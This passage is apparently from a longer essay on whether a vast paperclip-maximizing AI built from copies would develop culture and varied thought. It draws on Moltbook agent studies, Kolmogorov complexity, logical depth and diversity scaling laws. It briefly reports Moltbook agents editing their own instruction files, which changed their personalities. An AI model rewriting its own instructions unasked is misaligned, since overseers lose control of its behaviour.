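The naming game rewards copies for agreeing, but Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in 2026, has no such rule. Its agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied whether agents on Moltbook influence one another. The site had more than two million registered agents by then.

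The researchers measured how similar posts were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average content of the site settled within days, but individual posts remained very different. The researchers then compared the earlier and later posts of each agent that had written at least ten. Most agents had changed little, and they were no more likely to move towards the site's average than away from it.

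Approval from other agents had no visible effect on an agent's later posts either. The researchers picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring posts in groups of ten consecutive posts by the same agent. The agent's next ten posts were no more like the popular ones than they would have been with random scores. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it, compared with posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

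The researchers also looked for lasting leaders by tracking which agents attracted the most attention in the daily network of comments. Only a few stood out on any day, and those few kept changing. When the researchers posted questions asking who the site's most influential users were, the agents didn't agree and sometimes referred to things that didn't exist.

Other studies seem to contradict some of this. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, and that agents preferred to follow those with a good reputation score. But an agent can have many followers without changing what those followers write. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews reports of a lobster-themed religion on the site, which sounds like culture. It also describes evidence that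 an agent's behaviour depends mainly on a file of instructions that sets its personality, and much less on how others respond. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research that found agents mostly broadcast their own posts, with far less back-and-forth than on sites for people.

It is also hard to tell from reply records whether agents influence one another. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that replies show an association, not a cause. Two agents may write similar posts because they run on the same model or have similar instructions. People may also have influenced some of the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites a security report whose title calls the site a network "Any Human Can Control".

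The naming game and Moltbook differ in ways that probably explain most of the contrast. In the game, the copies had a reason to match one another, and each saw a short record of what its partners had done. Moltbook agents gained little by imitating anyone, and many had instructions to play a particular character. Some could edit their own instructions, and researchers have documented cases where this changed an agent's personality. So to create a culture, copies need a reason to learn from one another and a way to keep what they learn, as well as large numbers and constant contact.

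A paperclip maximizer's copies would want to adopt any trick that yielded more paperclips, and they would often need to agree on things like message formats and the sizes of parts. Within one star system, the best tricks would probably spread until every copy used them. Between distant systems, differences could last much longer, especially where several standards worked equally well and switching would use up resources.

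### What cultures add to invention

Cultural differences might also help the agent invent things. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that societies act as "collective brains" and that invention depends less on lone geniuses than people tend to think. They trace new ideas to lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. They expect a society to invent more when more people are in contact, when they learn from one another accurately, and when their ideas and practices vary more.

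Copies of one mind could learn from one another very accurately by sending exact files, and those at the same star could also stay in close contact. They would be more likely to lack variety, because they would start out alike and good ideas would quickly reach every copy nearby. Humans add some variety by accident when they copy a technique badly, but software can copy it perfectly.

Distance could supply some of the missing variety. Suppose two isolated groups each develop ten techniques. Each group can try 45 pairs of techniques. If all 20 techniques are different and the groups share them, they can try 190 pairs. A hundred of those pairs combine one technique from each group, so neither group could have tried them alone. If both groups had invented the same ten techniques, sharing them would give them no new pairs to try.

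Most combinations would probably be useless, and an agent near the end of its search might not bother to test them. The owner would also have to weigh this benefit against the advantages of uniform copies, which are easier to predict, check and merge, and less likely to drift from the goal. It could keep many of those advantages by fixing the design and goal everywhere while letting each region develop its own methods.

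## Does a larger system think more varied thoughts?

An agent that uses one design everywhere can grow to any size by running more copies of it. If the copies all do the same thing, growth adds almost nothing new, and the mathematics of computer programs can be used to bound the amount. If they do different things, there is no theorem for how varied their thinking will become, so the best evidence comes from organisms, ant colonies, organizations and cities, which tend to have more kinds of parts when they are larger.

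### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator for the other language.

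Zurek's *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (1989) defines the complexity of a physical state in the same way, as the number of bits in the smallest program that can reproduce it to a chosen accuracy. This lets us apply the definition to a population of minds.

Suppose the shortest description of one mind, including its memories, takes 10¹⁵ bits. A program that describes 10³⁰ identical copies needs the same 10¹⁵ bits, an instruction to repeat them, and the number of repetitions. Writing that number in binary takes about 100 digits, because 2¹⁰⁰ is slightly more than 10³⁰. In general,

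K(n copies) ≈ K(one copy) + log₂ n

at most, give or take a small amount for the instruction. Running a thousand times as many copies would add only ten more bits. The program would need extra information if the copies were scattered irregularly through space, but that information would be about where the minds are and not about what they think.

This result doesn't apply to copies with different inputs. If each copy remembers 1,000 bits that nobody could work out from the others' memories, the program has to include those bits for every copy. For 10³⁰ copies, that is 10³³ bits. Copies at different stars would easily meet this condition, since each could observe things that the others can't.

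But inputs can differ without adding much complexity. Suppose the agent numbers its copies from 1 to 10³⁰ and has each one test whether its own number is prime. No two copies do the same calculation, yet a short program that runs the same design on every number in that range describes them all.

The same is true of an agent that thinks for a long time without outside input or random events. To reproduce its state after 10³⁰ steps, a program needs only the starting state and the number of steps, which again adds about 100 bits. The agent might have proved a million theorems by then, but its Kolmogorov complexity would hardly have changed.

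High Kolmogorov complexity is just as poor a sign of thought, because an agent could reach an enormous value by filling its memory with radio static. Nearly all strings are as patternless as coin flips. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

An observer also couldn't measure the complexity reliably, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. For example, an ordinary file compressor shrinks the digits of pi no better than random digits, even though a short program can generate pi's digits.

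### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, on which static scores low. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. According to a transcript from Complexity Explorer, an educational site, random and trivial objects both have low depth. A program can print a million zeros quickly, and it can print a million coin flips quickly because it already contains them. A deep object, by contrast, contains "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

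A table of perfect moves for chess endgames, for example, has low Kolmogorov complexity and high depth. Its shortest description might be little more than the rules of chess and a search procedure, but a computer would need a long time to produce the table from them.

Identical copies add little depth, since a computer can work out one and then write it out repeatedly. Writing out 10³⁰ copies would take a very long time, but so would writing out 10³⁰ zeros.

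The two measures separate four cases:

| Contents of the agent's memory | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of a simple mind | Low | Low |
| Recorded static | High | Low |
| The result of one long, routine search | Low | High |
| Long studies of many different stars | High | High |

Bennett also wanted to distinguish a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has happened. If a factory controller could run any program but had only ever bent wire, the programs it had never run would not count towards its complexity.

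Depth measures how much work went into something, not how varied the work was. An agent could produce a very deep result by repeating the same routine for a billion years. To have both high complexity and high depth, it would have to take in a lot of unpredictable information and do a lot of thinking about it. A large agent could do this with copies of a single design, as long as the copies studied different things.

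### How the number of types grows

Whether large systems do become more varied is a question researchers can study by counting. They often summarize the results with a scaling law:

D = kN^β

Here, N is the size of the system, D is the number of types in it, and k is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly the number of types grows with size. If β is 1, doubling the size doubles the number of types, and if β is 0, the number of types never changes. When a system grows a million-fold, the number of types grows 1,000-fold if β is 0.5, but only about 4-fold if β is 0.1.

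The widest comparison comes from Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization*, published in *PNAS* in 2026. They counted the kinds of task that the members of a system perform. In a company these are occupations, and in a bacterium they are kinds of protein. The last column below shows what each exponent would imply for a million-fold increase in size.

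| System | Size | Types | β | Types multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and archaea | Protein molecules | Kinds of protein | 0.35 | 126 |
| Norwegian companies | Employees | Occupations | 0.46 | 575 |
| US federal agencies | Employees | Occupations | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| US universities, associate level | Faculty members | Academic programmes | 0.52 | 1,320 |
| US universities, bachelor level and above | Faculty members | Academic programmes | 0.57 | 2,630 |

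All five exponents are below 1, so larger systems have more types in total but fewer per member. Most newcomers do a job that someone already does. Yang and colleagues point out that a text's vocabulary grows in a similar way, a pattern linguists call Heaps' law.

Cities didn't fit the pattern. Across 422 US metropolitan areas, each doubling of the working population added about 89 occupations, whether the city was large or small. A city that grew at the average US rate for 2019 would gain about one occupation a year.

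### Did the cities run out of types or did the list?

In an earlier study of American cities, *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities* (2012, journal version 2014), Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn also found that the number of occupations levels off in large cities. But they attributed this to the official list of occupations, which had only 811 entries in 2010. A city can't have more listed occupations than the list contains, however many kinds of work its people do.

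They fitted the counts with the formula

D = 686·x^0.84 / (1 + x^0.84)

where x is the number of jobs in the city divided by 148,000. When x is small, D grows almost like x^0.84, and when x is large, D approaches a ceiling of 686. By this formula, a city that grows from 148,000 jobs to twice as many gains about 97 occupations, while one that grows from 4 million to 8 million gains only about 17.

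The researchers then grouped the occupations into broader categories and counted again. The curve had the same shape but levelled off at a lower ceiling, which suggests that the list's level of detail sets the ceiling. They concluded that with an infinitely detailed list, the number of occupations would keep growing with an exponent of 0.84, so each doubling of a city's workforce would multiply its occupations by about 1.8.

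The two studies largely agree on the counts but differ, mainly over whether the slowdown in large cities is real. In the middle of the range, the formula gives 97 new occupations per doubling, close to the 89 that Yang and colleagues found. In response to concerns about classification, Yang and colleagues note that officials regularly update the lists and that similar patterns appear in systems with quite different lists. This gives some reassurance about the general pattern but less about cities, which are the systems most likely to run out of listed categories.

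A city could add new occupations indefinitely without becoming much more varied by other measures. If Bettencourt and colleagues are right, common occupations keep a fixed share of the workers as the city grows, and the new ones are all rare. Their formula for the Herfindahl index approaches about 0.028, so the effective number of types at q = 2 never rises above about 35. A maximizer could similarly keep inventing new jobs while most of its minds keep doing a few old ones.

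### Cells in a body

A body is more like a single agent than a city is, because its cells mostly serve the same organism. In *Size and complexity among multicellular organisms*, Bell and Mooers (1997) estimated the number of cell types in a wide range of species. Larger organisms had more types, and not just because large species tend to be related to one another.

Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, measured how the number of cell types scales with the number of cells across 126 species and found an exponent of only 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.13). *Volvox*, a tiny green alga, has two cell types, while the human body has about 10¹⁴ cells and, by the count they use, more than 200 types.

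A single exponent didn't describe the data well, though. The exponent β was 0.21 for species with fewer than about 63,000 cells and 0.07 for larger ones. Among the larger species, size explained only 15% of the variation in the number of cell types. One species of fern had five cell types, far fewer than other land organisms of its size, while rainbow trout had 116.

Species that live on land also had more cell types than those that live in water, with averages of 25 and 8, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of cells. This fits Chlipala's expectation that an agent's variety depends on its environment as well as its size.

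Nearly all the cells in a body have the same genome, so they vary much more in role than in design. Having the same genes may even help cells take on different roles, because a cell that doesn't reproduce can still pass on its genes through its relatives. According to Fisher and colleagues, organisms whose cells can live only as part of a body always have genetically identical cells, and these organisms have more cell types than those whose cells can also live alone. A maximizer's copies could similarly take on very different jobs, since every job would serve the same goal.

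*Why isn't each cell its own cell type?* argues that bodies don't have far more cell types because each new type brings a smaller benefit than the last. It also shows how much the counts depend on the method. Most older counts were based on cell shape, while a recent project that measured gene activity identified more than 400 human cell types in 24 tissues. Fisher and colleagues expect better methods to raise the counts in all species by similar proportions, which would leave the exponent much the same.

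### Castes in ant colonies

Ant colonies fall somewhere between a body and a city. Workers often cooperate closely, but they aren't genetically identical and can have competing interests. In some species, workers belong to castes with bodies suited to different jobs.

In *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger colonies favoured more castes. They warn that a correlation alone can't establish this, because colony size is correlated with other things that could also affect how ants divide their work. Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014) had earlier studied one group of ants in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants* and found that workers varied more in size in larger colonies.

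Larger colonies also tend to have workers that differ more from their queens. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 546 species. At one extreme, workers are about the size of queens and can reproduce sexually. At the other, they are completely sterile and 300 times smaller than their queens.

These studies support the idea that size encourages division of labour, but they don't provide an exponent to compare with the others. They also mostly concern differences in bodies and reproduction, such as a soldier ant's larger head, and these tell us little about differences in thought.

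### Does a common goal speed up variety or slow it down?

Yang and colleagues think a system's goals and structure help explain why cities are different. An agency's managers can decide that it needs a new kind of expert, and the whole agency benefits when every necessary job is covered. A city has no common goal, and its new occupations come from many people's separate choices. The Santa Fe Institute's *New study helps explain how complex systems grow* compares cells, firms and agencies to organisms, and cities to ecosystems.

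Their model adds members one at a time. Each newcomer either starts a new function or joins an existing one, and the chance of starting a new one is

p = p₀ / Σ kᵢ^θ

where kᵢ is the number of members already in function i, and p₀ depends on the environment. The parameter θ determines how much large functions discourage new ones.

Suppose a system has 1,000 members in 25 functions. If θ is 0, each function counts as 1 in the sum, so the chance of a new function is p₀/25. New functions become rarer as the number of functions grows, and D ends up growing with the square root of N. If θ is 1, the sum is the total number of members, so the chance is p₀/1,000. New functions then become rarer as the whole system grows, and D grows with the logarithm of N.

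θ was nearer 0 for agencies, about 1 for cities, and in between for bacteria. Yang and colleagues estimated θ from how members were distributed among functions, and the same values then reproduced how the number of functions grew. This makes the model more convincing than a curve fitted to the counts alone. But a list with too few occupations would distort both the distribution and the counts for cities.

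In all three kinds of system, newcomers who joined an existing function were more likely to join a large one, but this likelihood rose less than proportionally with the function's size. In a typical city, a job with 100 workers attracted about 40 times as many newcomers as a job with one.

The related paper *A generative model of function growth explains hidden self-similarities* (2025) reports that as agencies grow, the number of functions with only a few members rises, while in large cities it falls. If a maximizer grew like an agency, it would keep adding small groups of specialists, even if most of its minds did common jobs.

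Bell and Mooers's results point the other way. They found that the number of cell types in a body, where the division of labour is cooperative, grew more slowly with size than the number of species in an ecological community, where it is competitive. Their explanation is that a specialized cell has to share what it makes with the whole body. In a body of a thousand cells, one cell that makes a useful chemical might do some good, but in a body of a trillion its contribution would be negligible. A new species doesn't have this problem, because it can survive on what it gets for itself.

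A common goal is therefore associated with faster growth in one comparison and slower in the other. I don't think either comparison settles what a maximizer would do.

 

Bell and Mooers's explanation also applies better to materials than to ideas. A chemical gets diluted when more cells share it, but a proof is as useful to each copy of an agent when a trillion copies share it as when ten do. One unusual researcher could therefore be worth having even in an enormous agent, if its discoveries could reach the rest of it, whereas a single repair machine would make no noticeable difference to a galaxy of factories.

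### From cities to stars

The figures for human organizations probably overstate how many roles copyable minds would need, since copies don't have to learn their skills separately. The exponent for agencies happens to match the square root in the break-even rule for specialists, but the square root in that rule comes from an invented formula for energy savings.

Extrapolating these exponents to a cosmic agent also gives very different answers. Suppose a human body, with 10¹⁴ cells of 200 types, grew to 10³⁰ cells. The number of cell types would rise to about 2,600 with the exponent for large organisms, 0.07, and to 20 billion with the exponent for federal agencies. The exponent for organisms also changed at 63,000 cells, so it could easily change again between the size of a whale and the size of a galaxy.

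Most of these studies compare different systems at one time rather than following one system as it grows. *Organismal size, metabolism and the evolution of complexity in metazoans* notes that larger animals have more cell types across major groups, but not among close relatives. Adding cells to the same basic kind of animal doesn't reliably add new cell types. Adding copies to a maximizer might not add new ways of thinking either, unless the agent also changed how it organized them.

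A maximizer without rivals would have no other agent to borrow from, so it would also have to invent things that other systems can borrow. Yang and colleagues point out that an agency or a city usually gets a new function by adopting one that already exists elsewhere, and that this may account for most of the growth they measured. Bacteria can also pick up genes from other bacteria. The maximizer's regions could borrow only from one another.

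Finally, these studies measure role variety rather than content variety. A maximizer could run out of useful new jobs long before it ran out of new things to think about, or it could keep creating jobs that all involved much the same thinking.

### Whether duplicates add value

Some people would see value in a vast intelligence even if its goal were pointless. In the online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one participant suggested that a paperclip maximizer could do fairly well on theories that value scientific and technical achievement. Another saw no difference between a maximizer and an unchanging bacterium that filled the universe with copies of itself, because people usually value life for its diversity and potential. How these people should rate a huge but repetitive mind depends on whether duplicates add value.

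Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, which he finds hard to believe. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on Unification nobody could cause new pain or pleasure. On Duplication, 10³⁰ identical happy minds would have 10³⁰ happy experiences.

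That need not make them 10³⁰ times as valuable. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that everyone lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies running in different places. Its owners can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai would choose to keep one for certain. He also notes that people see little value in a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind. This intuition conflicts with forms of utilitarianism that give every individual full value, and Dai doesn't claim to know how to resolve the conflict. He leaves open what to say about copies that are almost identical, which would include most of a maximizer's factory controllers. If only exact duplicates lost value, a single different sensor reading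 could restore a controller's full value.
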